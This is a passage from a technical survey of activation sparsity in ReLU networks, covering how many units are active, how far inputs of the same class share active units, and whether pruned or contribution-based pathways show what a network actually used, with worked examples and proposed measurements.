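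To choose the cut-off, Szatkowski and colleagues look for the largest share of values they can remove while the model retains 99% of its accuracy. This share was generally higher for larger models, but it also depended on the task. For the hidden values of one model, LLaDA-8B, it was 51% on a test of pronoun resolution and 83% on questions about everyday physical tasks, which gives effective densities of 49% and 17%. Like the 13.5% of channels that routing keeps, effective density measures how much of a network is needed, not how many units are active.

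In convolutional networks, the measured fraction of active units also depends on whether one counts positions or whole channels. Suppose a channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, each active independently with probability 0.05. On average, 5% of the positions are active, but the probability that at least one is active is 1 − 0.95¹⁹⁶, or more than 99.99%. In real images, neighbouring positions tend to be active together, which makes the gap between the two measures smaller.

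In language models, too, the number of active units depends on whether an input is a token or a passage. In the first layer of T5, 99% of the units were on for more than 1% of tokens. If a unit is on for 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it has a 99.4% chance of being on at least once in a passage of 512 tokens. So even if few units are on for each token, almost the whole layer can be on at least once in the passage. Comparing inputs by their active units therefore requires specifying whether an input is a token or a passage.

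Dead units, which are never active, make a layer look sparser than it is. Lomeli and colleagues found that many units in their ReLU model had weights close to zero and were useless. If half the units in a layer with a density of 5.2% are dead, the density among the rest is 10.4%, and the overlap expected by chance between two inputs doubles from about 2.7% to 5.5%. The dead units disappeared in the model that switched from SiLUs to ReLUs, which partly explains its higher density. Every unit in T5's first layer was active at least occasionally, so its low density has a different cause. About 93.5% of those units were active for less than 10% of tokens.

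### Why a layer without biases cannot be sparse everywhere

A theorem in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, September 2026) limits where low density can come from. If a ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases, and each input in a ball around the origin activates at most k units, then at most 2k of its units have non-zero weights.

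The proof compares each input with its opposite. Without a bias, replacing x with −x changes z to −z, so a unit with negative z at x is off there and on at −x. Some x in the ball gives every unit a non-zero z, because each unit's z is zero only on a flat slice through the origin, and finitely many slices cannot fill the ball. For that x, every unit is on at exactly one of x and −x. Since at most k units are on at each point, the network has at most 2k units. The density among non-zero units must therefore reach at least 50% somewhere in the ball.

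Negative biases remove this limit. For example, if six units in the plane have weight vectors of length 1 spaced 60 degrees apart and no biases, almost every input turns on exactly three of them. If each unit instead has a bias of −√3/2 (about −0.87) and inputs have length 1 or less, a unit turns on only when the input lies within 30 degrees of its direction, so no two units are ever on together.

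Li, Sha and colleagues use the same bias in higher dimensions, where the number of directions at least 60 degrees apart grows exponentially with dimension. Their construction shows that a layer with 768-dimensional inputs could have more than 10²⁰ units, with at most one active for any input. However, many inputs, including all those with a small norm, activate no units.

A layer without biases can still be sparse on a restricted set of inputs. If every input points along one of the positive coordinate axes, a layer with one unit per axis has exactly one active unit for each input. Li, Sha and colleagues stress that their theorem requires sparsity throughout the ball, not only on the training data.

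The MLPs in the model trained by Cetin and colleagues have no biases, so the proof's comparison of an input with its opposite applies to each layer separately. If a token's vector turns on 30 of a layer's 5,632 units, the opposite vector would turn on nearly all the others. The model is sparse because the vectors its MLPs receive in practice lie on the side where most units are off.

Training could produce this arrangement by using the average input as a substitute for a bias. Write an input as x = m + d, where m is the average over all inputs and d is the deviation from it. Then

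z = w·m + w·d

The term w·m is the same for every input, so it acts as a bias. If training makes it strongly negative for most units, the density falls even though the layer has no bias parameters. Subtracting m from the layer's inputs and counting again would test this. If the density returned to about 50%, the sparsity would come mainly from a shared offset. The units could still be part detectors, since a detector needs a threshold, but the low density would be evidence only that the threshold was high.

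### How low density has to be

If a layer's atoms are orthogonal, thresholding finds the exact code however many units are active. The number of active units becomes a problem when the layer has more units than inputs.

Each MLP in T5-Base has 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units. Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving about half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same signal, one with at most 384 atoms and the other with at most 385. So if codes can use up to 385 of the 3,072 atoms (12.5%), some signals have more than one code.

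At the other extreme, a code is guaranteed to be unique if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the mutual coherence. The Welch bound, which limits how close to orthogonal a given number of vectors can be, implies that μ is at least 0.031 for 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 16 active units even with the best possible dictionary. The table gives both results for the other models, treating each unit's incoming weights (the gate's weights in a gated MLP) as its atom.

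| Model with ReLUs | Inputs | Units | Active on average | Unique at best up to | Ambiguity certain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 768 | 3,072 | 83 | 16 | 385 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 3,072 | 194 | 16 | 385 |
| 2025 language model | 1,536 | 8,960 | 466 | 22 | 769 |
| 2026 language model, no penalty | 2,048 | 5,632 | 911 | 28 | 1,025 |
| 2026 language model, mild penalty | 2,048 | 5,632 | under 30 | 28 | 1,025 |

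All five models have, on average, few enough active units for a sparse code to be possible. The four trained without a penalty are far from the range where theory could guarantee one. The penalised model is at the edge of that range, but only if its atoms are as close to orthogonal as geometry allows, and the tokens that activate the most units far exceed the limit. The image networks of 2011 are harder to judge because most of their hidden layers had as many units as inputs, so their atoms could have been orthogonal.

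Measuring how the number of active units changes with the content of the input would be a better test than measuring average density. An experimenter could train a network on artificial images built from known parts and then show it images with one, two, four and eight parts. If active units stand for parts, their number should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parts, and a given part should turn on the same units in every image. A random layer with biases set to give the same average density would serve as the control. The images would need equal overall contrast, because a stronger input can push more units past their thresholds even if it contains no more parts.

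## How far inputs of one class share active units

The most direct count of shared active units comes from a paper on software testing. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network by the share of units that at least one of the images activates. This measure makes sense only if different kinds of image activate different units. To check this, they ran 200 pairs of MNIST digits, 100 with the same label and 100 with different labels, through LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For each pair, they counted all the units that both images activated, whereas studies of pathways first select the important units.

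### Counts from one small network

| Pairs | Active units per image | Shared units | Active for at least one image | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 0.79 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 | 121.3 | 0.38 |
| Random sets of about this size | 84 | 26.3 | 141.7 | 0.19 |

The active and shared units in the first two rows are averages reported by Pei and colleagues. The other values are calculated. For two images of the same digit, 84.1 + 84.1 − 74.2 = 94.0 units are active for at least one of the two images, so the index is about 74.2/94.0 = 0.79. The network has 268 units, so the density p for the random sets is 84/268, or 0.31, and the chance formula p/(2 − p) gives an index of 0.19.

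Pei and colleagues do not report how much the counts varied between pairs, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap of 28 shared units. Even if the counts had a standard deviation of 25 units, the gap between two averages of 100 pairs each would have a standard error of only about 3.5 units.

Their conclusion that inputs of different classes tend to activate different neurons is true only in comparison with same-class pairs. Of the units that one digit activates, 55% are also active for a different digit, nearly twice as many as chance would give.

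Many papers instead compare patterns by Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, use it for patterns that a network learns without labels. In LeNet-5, two images of the same digit differ in 19.8 of 268 units on average, and images of two different digits differ in 75.4. The patterns therefore agree on 93% of units for the same digit and 72% for different digits. These percentages look high because they include units that are off for both images. At a density of 5%, two random patterns agree on 90.5% of units, although their Jaccard index is about 0.03.

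### A baseline from each unit's firing rate

Random sets ignore differences between units, so a better baseline uses each unit's firing rate pᵢ, the fraction of all images that activate unit i. If someone draws two images independently, both activate unit i with probability pᵢ². Adding up over the units gives

expected shared units = Σ pᵢ²

expected units active for at least one image = Σ (2pᵢ − pᵢ²)

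The first sum divided by the second is the firing-rate baseline for the Jaccard index. This baseline is p/(2 − p) if all units have the same rate p, and higher if the rates differ, because units with high rates contribute disproportionately to Σ pᵢ². Both sums hold even when units tend to fire together, since correlations do not change the average of a sum.

The expected number of shared units is therefore just the average over all random pairs, whatever their labels. This makes it possible to estimate the baseline for LeNet-5 without knowing any unit's rate. MNIST has ten roughly equally common digits, so about one random pair in ten has matching labels:

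0.1 × 74.2 + 0.9 × 45.9 = 48.7 shared units

The corresponding baseline index is 0.41. The index for images of different digits is slightly lower, at 0.38, while the index for images of the same digit is much higher, at 0.79.

The same reasoning shows where the excess comes from. Within a class c, a unit has its own firing rate pᵢc, and two images of that class share Σ pᵢc² units on average. Averaged over equally common classes, this exceeds the baseline by

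Σ (variance of unit i's firing rate across classes)

A unit that is on for every image adds one to every count of shared units but nothing to this excess. A unit that is on for every 8 and for no other digit adds one to the count for a pair of eights and nothing to the count for a pair of different digits. The 74.2 shared units then split into three parts:

| Source | Shared units |
|---|---|
| Expected if all units had the same firing rate | 26.1 |
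| Added by differences in overall firing rate between units | 22.6 |
| Added by differences in firing rate between classes | 25.5 |

About a third of the within-class overlap is therefore specific to the class. This class effect is still large relative to its maximum, at 72% of what is possible. Two images that activate 84.1 units each can share at most 84.1, which is 35.4 more than the baseline of 48.7.

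### Units that are on for nearly everything

A small number of always-on units can produce much of the overlap between classes. Suppose 36 of the 268 units were on for every image, and each of the other 232 was on for about 20% of images, independently of the rest. An image would then activate about 84 units, and two unrelated images would share about 46, which matches the counts for different digits.

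Leaving out the 36 always-on units would lower the overlap index from 0.79 to 0.66 for the same digit and from 0.38 to 0.12 for different digits, which would widen the gap between the two from 0.41 to 0.54.

In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) recorded the activation patterns of ResNet-50, a residual image classifier, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. More than 10% of the units in the second recorded ReLU layer were on for every photograph, as were more than 15% in the third. Each of these two layers has 802,816 units, counting each position separately, so any two of the photographs share at least 80,000 active units in the second layer and 120,000 in the third. In the first and fourth recorded layers, more than 10% of the units were off for every photograph.

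### What DeepXplore counted as a unit

The LeNet-5 count depends on the threshold above which an output counts as active. Pei and colleagues normally set it to 0, but in a neighbouring experiment they used 0.75 after rescaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. They must have used a lower threshold for the pair counts, probably 0. At 0.75, ten random images together activated only 25.7% of LeNet-5, or about 69 units, fewer than the 84 that a single image activated in the pair experiment.

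Pei and colleagues do not break down their total of 268 units by layer. A standard LeNet-5 has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 channels, followed by layers of 120, 84 and 10 units. If each channel counts as one unit, the total is 236. Counting the pooled copy of each channel adds 22. Counting the ten outputs both before and after softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities, adds another ten and brings the total to 268. The same rule gives 52 for LeNet-1, a smaller network with 4 and 12 channels, which matches the total Pei and colleagues report. The rule is inferred from the totals, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

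If the inference is right, the count includes many entries that are on for nearly every image. Probabilities are always above zero, and most channels probably respond somewhere in most digits. At a threshold of 0, as many as 54 entries (44 for the channels and their pooled copies, and ten probabilities) could be on for every image. The true number must be lower, because if all 54 were always on, different digits would share at least 54 units, and they shared only 45.9 on average. Either some channels stayed off for many images, or the threshold was somewhat above zero. Even so, these entries could easily supply the 36 always-on units of the example. Counting only hidden units, each once, might show less overlap in both rows and a sharper contrast between them.

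### Patterns that most of a class follows

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for sets of units that a whole class has in common, which comparing pairs does not reveal. They wanted a precise description of each class that a computer could check. They chose a tolerance δ, such as 0.99, and listed for each class the units active for at least a fraction δ of its training images and the units active for at most 1 − δ. An image follows the class's pattern if every unit on the first list is on and every unit on the second is off. All other units can be in either state.

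The test used the 10,000 MNIST test images and fully connected networks with 256 units per layer. The totals below sum the results for the ten digits.

| Tolerance δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

Lowering δ adds more units to the pattern, and an image has to match all of them. If a pattern fixed 100 units, and each was independently in its required state for 99% of the class, only 37% of images would follow the whole pattern. Geng and colleagues define a pattern with tolerance δ as one that a fraction δ of the class follows, but their algorithm applies δ to each unit separately, so only 78% of images follow the patterns for δ = 0.99.

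In a toy network with six units, trained on 20 points in a plane, the pattern for one class fixed five units and the pattern for the other fixed four. The number of units that an MNIST pattern fixes is not reported.

For each MNIST digit, they calculated what share of the units in its pattern also belonged to the pattern of another digit. For the other digit with the greatest overlap, the share was 93 to 98% at δ = 1.00 and 83 to 91% at δ = 0.99. Their formula does not specify whether a unit counts as common when one pattern needs it on and the other needs it off. Such a unit probably does not count, because every unit belongs to every pattern at δ = 0.5, so a count that ignored the states would give 100%, whereas they report 90 to 93%.

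These shares include units that are off in both patterns, so they cannot be compared with the Jaccard indices for LeNet-5. They suggest that the patterns for two digits differ in only a minority of units. At δ = 0.99, the patterns have more than four-fifths of their units in common but still distinguish the digits almost perfectly. Geng and colleagues also used a network verification program to prove that no input can follow two of these patterns at once. At δ = 1.00, for any two digits they chose, they could construct an input that followed both patterns.

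Sharing was weaker for photographs. In a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs trained on CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues found no patterns at δ = 1.00, meaning that no unit had the same state for every training image of a class. A single unusual or mislabelled image can break such a pattern, so the result does not rule out substantial overlap between most images of a class.

### Estimating likely patterns for each class

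Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, estimated each class's patterns from the network's weights instead of collecting them from examples. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on MNIST, modelled the images of each digit as a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training images, and calculated how likely each unit was to be active. To produce a set of likely patterns for each digit, their method fixes the units whose probability is far from one half and lets the others vary, up to a maximum of ten to limit the number of combinations.

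When the method fixed every unit with a probability above 0.6 or below 0.4, the sets contained the patterns of 1 to 16% of test images, depending on the digit. When it fixed only units above 0.9 or below 0.1, they contained the patterns of 63 to 100%. Images of one digit therefore seem to agree on some units and vary on many others.

The high coverage is less impressive given that a set can contain up to 2³⁰ patterns, or about a billion, if ten units can vary in each of the three layers. The results also include only images of the digit that each set describes. They omit the share of images of other digits that fall into the same set, so they do not show that the patterns are specific to a class.

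Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, looked for a division between classes. They built a graph linking activation patterns whose regions of the input space share a boundary, then split it in two with a standard method that does not use the class labels. In binary classification, the split appeared to correlate with the boundary between the classes.

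### Differences between layers and classes

A count for a whole network combines layers that may behave differently, and an average over all different-class pairs combines similar and dissimilar classes. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) compares the activations of the ten MNIST digits in fully connected networks of increasing width. Between the hidden layer and the output, the classes became more independent as the number of hidden units grew. Digits with similar shapes, such as 3 and 8 or 4 and 9, had more similar activations than pairs such as 6 and 7. The figure of 45.9 shared units for different digits in LeNet-5 probably averages over a similar range.

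A class may also have several typical patterns. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide each class into clusters to recognise inputs unlike the training data. In fully connected networks, they group images by the Hamming distance between their patterns. In convolutional networks, they compare the fraction of positions at which each channel is active, so moving an object within the picture has little effect on the comparison.

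For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, the method uses about 70 clusters per class by default. Using more clusters improved detection on this dataset, as would be expected if a class contained several distinct groups. But the method records the range of activations in each cluster, and smaller clusters have narrower ranges even without distinct groups, so the improvement is only indirect evidence of such groups.

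CIFAR-10 images formed compact clusters that matched their classes in a two-dimensional map of one convolutional layer's activation fractions. Yahiaoui and colleagues expect early layers to reflect similarity between the raw inputs and late layers to reflect class. They illustrate this with a small network on two-dimensional data, but do not count shared units layer by layer in their image classifiers.

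### Changes during training

Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, followed several convolutional networks as they learned CIFAR-10. They treated the on/off states of all channels at one position in an image as a pattern and counted how often each pattern occurred. To see when a layer settled, they compared its counts with those at the end of training, using a version of the Jaccard index that accounts for frequency. The index therefore measures similarity between two stages of training, not between two inputs.

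In a 20-layer network without skip connections, the lower layers settled first:

| Stage of training | First block | Second block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the learning rate fell at epoch 100 | about 50% | about 17% | 6–7% |
| Soon after it fell | about 97% | about 60% | about 30% |

Other designs, such as PyramidNet, settled more evenly across layers. Hartmann and colleagues also found that activation patterns rarely repeated exactly. Early in training, the most common pattern in the deeper layers already made up less than 0.001% of all observations. Images of one class seldom have identical patterns, though they may still share many active units.

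Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, tracked changes in activation patterns in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and the ReLU layers of transformers. On a fixed set of validation inputs, these changes died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights. For most of these networks, then, it should matter little exactly when overlap is measured late in training.

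The rule has exceptions. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a network with 16 hidden units, trained on a two-class version of MNIST, in which units kept switching on and off late in training. In such a small layer, one switch noticeably changes the index. If two images activate eight units each and share six, their index is 0.6. If one of the shared units turns off for one image, the index drops to 0.5.

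### A measurement for larger models

None of these studies compares same-class with different-class pairs in a recent large model. The nearest-neighbour tests by Srivastava and colleagues and by Göring and colleagues cannot replace that comparison, because a vote among neighbours can succeed even when only a few units differ between classes. The direct counts of shared active units come from DeepXplore's 200 pairs in one small network.

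A count for a large model would be cheap, because the average over all pairs depends only on firing rates. Suppose a class has n test images and k of them activate a unit. Both images then activate the unit in a fraction

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

of same-class pairs. For a unit that is on for 40 of 50 images, this is 64%. Adding up the fractions over all units gives the average number of shared units for every same-class pair at once. The same counters, combined across classes, give the figures for different-class pairs and the firing-rate baseline. A vision transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 hidden units and 1,000 classes needs about 37 million counters and one pass through the test images.

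The following procedure would avoid the problems in the existing counts:

1. Use a trained image classifier with ReLUs and a language model with ReLUs, along with an untrained copy of each. For the language model, a class could consist of all positions in a text that have the same next token.
2. Record only the hidden ReLU outputs, and count each unit once. Set the cut-off at zero, then repeat the count with higher cut-offs.
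3. Where a network applies the same units at many positions, draw one position at random from each image and treat it as the input, because nearly every unit may be on somewhere in the image.
4. For every layer, report the density, the overlap within and between classes, and the firing-rate baseline. Report each pair of classes separately as well, so that similar classes are visible.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling images, not pairs, because each image belongs to many pairs.

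The most informative single measure would be how far the overlap between same-class pairs rises above the baseline, as a share of the largest possible rise. In LeNet-5 this share was 72%. A similar share in the hidden layers of a large trained model, and a much lower one in its untrained copy, would confirm that training produces strong overlap within classes. A share of a few per cent would mean that most of the shared units fire for inputs of every class.

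The variation between pairs can show whether a class has one typical pattern or several, which the average cannot. If units fired independently within a class, each at its own rate q, the number of shared units would have a variance of Σ q²(1 − q²). A much larger variance would mean that units tend to fire in groups. Plotting the counts for individual pairs would then show whether the counts form separate clusters, as they might if a class of dogs included both close-up portraits and distant views.

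## Whether selected pathways show what the network used

For overlap within a class, Khakzar and colleagues cite a method by Yu and colleagues that selects the filters most important for a whole class. They do not cite DeepXplore's count of shared units or any other count of active units for this.

### The source cited for same-class overlap

Yu and colleagues scored each filter (the weights that a channel shares) in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, separately for each class. The score was the filter's average activation over images of the class, multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients of the class's output with respect to the filter's activations. They kept the top 10% of filters (52 of 512) in each of the last six convolutional layers and every filter in the earlier layers. They set the output layer's biases to zero and did not retrain the network.

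Each reduced network then had to accept images of one class and reject the rest. On average, it accepted 98.6% of the images in its own class and 11.0% of those in other classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at these rates a network would accept 986 images from its own class and 990 from the other nine. About half of the images it accepted would therefore be from the wrong class.

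Yu and colleagues call the critical paths of different classes almost exclusive but give no figure for the overlap. At this density, a low overlap would be weak evidence of specialised filters, because two random sets of 52 filters out of 512 share only about five, a Jaccard index of 0.05. Their better evidence is that average activation varied more between classes in higher layers, and that the three leading filters for cats affected the output for cats much more than any other output.

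The method produces one list of filters per class, so it can't show how many active units two cat images share. Averaging can even favour filters that few cat images activate. Suppose one filter outputs 10 for a fifth of cat images and zero for the rest, while another outputs 1 for all of them. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1, but both images activate it in only 4% of pairs. The citation therefore supports separation between classes, but not the sentence that Khakzar and colleagues attach to it. DeepXplore would have been the better reference for that sentence.

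### Gates fitted to one image

The 2018 routing method of Wang and colleagues does work on single images. Its gates multiply the output of each channel, and the fitting goes as follows:

1. All gates start at 1, so the gated network gives exactly the original class probabilities.
2. The loss is the cross-entropy between the original and the new probabilities, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. At the first step the probabilities agree, so only the penalty acts and every gate shrinks by the same amount.
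3. As the gates shrink, the probabilities drift from the original. The gradient then pushes up the gates of channels that would bring them back.
4. After each step, the method sets negative gates to zero and caps the rest at 10.
5. After 30 steps, it returns the gates with the lowest loss among those that left the top prediction unchanged. If there are none, it resets all gates to 1.

The procedure never uses the true label, so it also finds a pathway when the prediction is wrong. The pathway consists of the channels with gates above zero. It contained 13.51% of channels in VGG-16 and, according to the supplementary material by Wang, Su and colleagues, 22.43% in AlexNet and 12.02% in ResNet-50. For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the channels with the smallest activations, 2% at a time, until the top prediction changed. This left 88.77% of the channels in VGG-16, though this method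 could not rescale the remaining channels.

These percentages depend on the settings. With the published step size and momentum, a gate that has no effect on the prediction takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0. If the procedure stopped after 25 steps, the gate would still be at about 0.17 and its channel would count as part of the pathway.

Removing channels from the original network is a more direct test. When Wang and colleagues removed the 1% of pathway channels with the largest gates, top-prediction accuracy dropped by 33.84%. That 1% is five or six channels per image, or 0.13% of all channels in VGG-16. So some channels in these pathways clearly matter, although removing a random set of equally active channels would have been a useful control.

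Wang and colleagues then grouped 50,000 ImageNet photographs by their gates, one layer at a time. The groups matched the classes better in higher layers. Part of this match comes from the method, because the gates have to reproduce the network's class probabilities, which are similar for two photographs that the network assigns to the same class. Two such photographs could therefore have similar gates in the last layers even if they activated rather different channels.

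Groups within a class are less open to this objection, because the target is much the same for all the images. For the tench, a fish, one group contained side views of the fish lying horizontally and another contained squatting anglers holding their catch. Photographs of acoustic guitars split into singers on stage and guitars seen from the front. Wang and colleagues also asked online workers to compare groupings for 100 classes. The workers found the groups based on gates more consistent in 52% of judgements, and the groups based on activations of the last pooling layer more consistent in 22%. The gates had an advantage in this comparison, because they came from all 13 convolutional layers and the activations came from only one. Still, pathways seem to follow pose and layout as well as class, as they would if a class had several typical patterns.

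### Tracing contributions backwards

*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) selects pathways without fitting. The method starts at the output for the predicted class and calculates how much each unit in the layer below contributes to it, which is the unit's activation times the connecting weight. It keeps the smallest number of connections whose contributions add up to at least half of the output's value, then repeats this for every unit kept, layer by layer, down to the input.

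In the earlier six-unit layer, where the output was 1.22, the rule keeps only unit 3, whose contribution of 1.4 is more than half of that. The path can never include inactive units, because they contribute zero. It also excludes units with negative contributions, so it doesn't show which units lowered the output.

For each class, Qiu and colleagues take the union of the paths of all correctly classified training images. In LeNet-5, the unions for two digits had an average Jaccard index of about 0.5, counted over connections. The digit 1 was the most distinctive, with an average of about 0.35, and 5 and 8 had the most similar paths, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues describe this as specialisation, but the paths also overlap heavily. The paths of all ten digits together cover 13.8% of the network's connections, and two random sets of that size would have an index of only 0.07.

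They also measured what share of a new image's path lies inside the union for its predicted class. For ordinary MNIST images this share was almost always close to 1. This is weak evidence of strong overlap within a class, because a union includes rare connections along with common ones. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. If each image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a connection, independently of the others, the probability that the union omits it is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%.

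In an extreme case, each image could use a random 1% of some pool of connections. Two images would then have a Jaccard index of 0.005, but the union over 6,000 images would contain the entire pool, so every new image would match that union perfectly. If all digits drew on the same pool, each new image would match the other nine digits' unions just as well.

A comparison with the wrong digits' unions would show how much of the match is specific to the class. Two unions of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their connections, so a match of two-thirds or more with a wrong digit would be unsurprising. Qiu and colleagues come closest to this comparison with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. On MNIST, most of these images did not fully match the union for their new, wrong class. A detector built on such matches scored 0.92 to 0.95,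 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paths therefore carry some information about class, but we can infer little from this about how much the paths of two ordinary images of the same digit overlap.

### How pruning can switch on new units

Khakzar and colleagues themselves raise the main criticism of pathways found by pruning, which is that a small group of units may preserve the output in a way the full network did not use.

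For example, suppose a network has four units, and an input gives units A and B an output of 1 each. In the next layer, C = max(0, B) and D = max(0, A − 2B), and the network's output is C + D.

| | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without A and D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the full network, the output comes entirely from B through C. Unit D is off because B suppresses it, and removing A alone doesn't change the output. A and D by themselves also give an output of 1, because without B nothing suppresses D. Both pairs preserve the output with two units, so the pruning objective scores them equally, even though only B and C produced the original output.

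Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find such solutions in a real network. It estimates how much each unit affects the output, removes the units with the smallest non-zero effect, and repeats. Units with no effect stay in, including all those that are off, and some of the off units switch on as others are removed. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been off in the full network.

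This figure shows that the objective permits bad solutions, but not that ordinary pruning usually finds them. The share was about 8% when the gates started from 1, as in Wang and colleagues' original method. Pathways from gates with random starting values matched the active set less closely. Pathways from gates that started from 1 also overlapped well with those that Khakzar and colleagues selected by contribution. Khakzar and colleagues think this overlap explains why Wang and colleagues saw meaningful patterns. The criticism therefore makes the 13.51% figure less trustworthy as a description of what VGG-16 used, but it doesn't make the pathways worthless.

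Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximise the output when only one pathway is available. For a photograph of figs, a contribution pathway with 2% of the units produced recognisable figs. Most pruning pathways produced images that resembled noise, though those found with gates started from 1 again did better. With the whole active set, the image resembled the original photograph. This fits the idea that the active set encodes the input, but a random network's activation pattern also constrains which inputs could have produced it. The evidence is a few chosen pictures, with no random network for comparison.

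The same problem turned up later in research on directions. Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state for one input with the same part from another input, to test whether that part carries some property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which patching along the sum of two hidden units has the same effect as patching a third. For example, a network could have hidden units h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and output 2h₂ + h₃. The output is then x, and all of it comes through h₃. Patching an input of 1 with an input of 3 along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ raises both units by 1. The change in h₂ adds 2 to the output, which becomes 3. This matches the output for an input of 3, so the patch appears to succeed completely, but it works through h₂, which is zero for every normal input.

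*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language model in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP gave −8% on the same measure. When patching part of a state has a much larger effect than patching the whole, the edit has probably activated a dormant pathway. The paper also cites a reply by Wu and others that defends such effects as meaningful.

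### Selecting units by contribution

As an alternative to pruning, Khakzar and colleagues rank units by contribution. Their reference point is the Shapley value from game theory, a unit's average effect on the output over all possible groups of other units in its layer. In a layer of N units, each unit has 2ᴺ⁻¹ such groups, far too many to test. One of their two contribution scores, based on the average gradient, approximates this value in 50 steps. Within a layer, these scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output with that layer set to zero, so units in different layers can be compared.

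In the four-unit example, these scores are 1 for B and C and zero for A and D, as they should be. Scoring inactive units as zero assumes, as the sparse-coding view does, that an output of zero means a feature is absent. Someone who sees units as switches could object that D matters by being off, because A would affect the output if D were on.

Khakzar and colleagues also prove that a contribution pathway is locally linear. They replace every unit outside the pathway with a constant equal to its value for the input at hand. The remaining network behaves as a linear function in a small ball around the input, because each unit in the pathway has a positive z and needs some minimum change in the input to switch off. For one unit, the distance to that point is

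|z| / (length of the gradient of z)

so a unit with z = 0.3 and a gradient of length 2 can't switch off until the input has moved by 0.15. The smallest such distance in the pathway sets the size of the ball.

The proof assumes only that the selected units are active. A random selection of active units would also give a locally linear network, so the theorem doesn't show that a pathway contains the units the network used. The theorem is useful in practice because the gradient of this partly frozen network is constant near the input and gives a map of which pixels matter.

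If these maps pick out important pixels, that is indirect evidence that the pathways show what the network used. In one test, Khakzar and colleagues removed the pixels that a map rated least important and measured how much the output changed. In another, they removed the pixels rated most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. The numbers are areas under the resulting curves, and lower is better in both tests. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird photographs.

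| Map | Least important pixels removed, ImageNet | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value × gradient | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Pixel value × average gradient | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Pathway, activation × gradient | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway, activation × average gradient | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Pathway maps did much better than maps that apply the same formulas to pixels. They also passed a third test, in which a map should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. But Grad-CAM, which takes a weighted sum of the channels in the last convolutional layer and selects no pathway, did about equally well. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that scoring units works better because a unit responds to a whole group of related pixels, and this would be true with or without a pathway. They didn't make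 maps from pruning pathways, which they considered senseless, or from random sets of active units. The results therefore support scoring hidden units more than they support the particular pathways.

### Active units that contribute little

A strongly active unit can still contribute little to the prediction. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example of a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball. Among the channels they examined in a ResNet-101, the most active detected balls and the second most active detected dogs' heads. They judged the ball detector irrelevant from what it responds to, without removing it to test its effect, but a network might well treat a ball as evidence for a dog.

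Removing the selected units gives firmer evidence of whether the network used them. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected one MLP unit in each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16 and set all 12 to zero. Accuracy changed by 0.07% when they chose the most active unit in each layer, and fell by 2.40% when they chose units by their joint effect on the output. In a similar transformer with different pretraining, accuracy fell by 2.80% and 26.50%, respectively.

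They also found that certain units recur in the paths of images from the same class, and that the paths of related classes contain similar units. As with the 2018 gates, the target contributes to this result. The score measures the effect on the probability of the correct label, which is the same for all images in a class and differs between classes.

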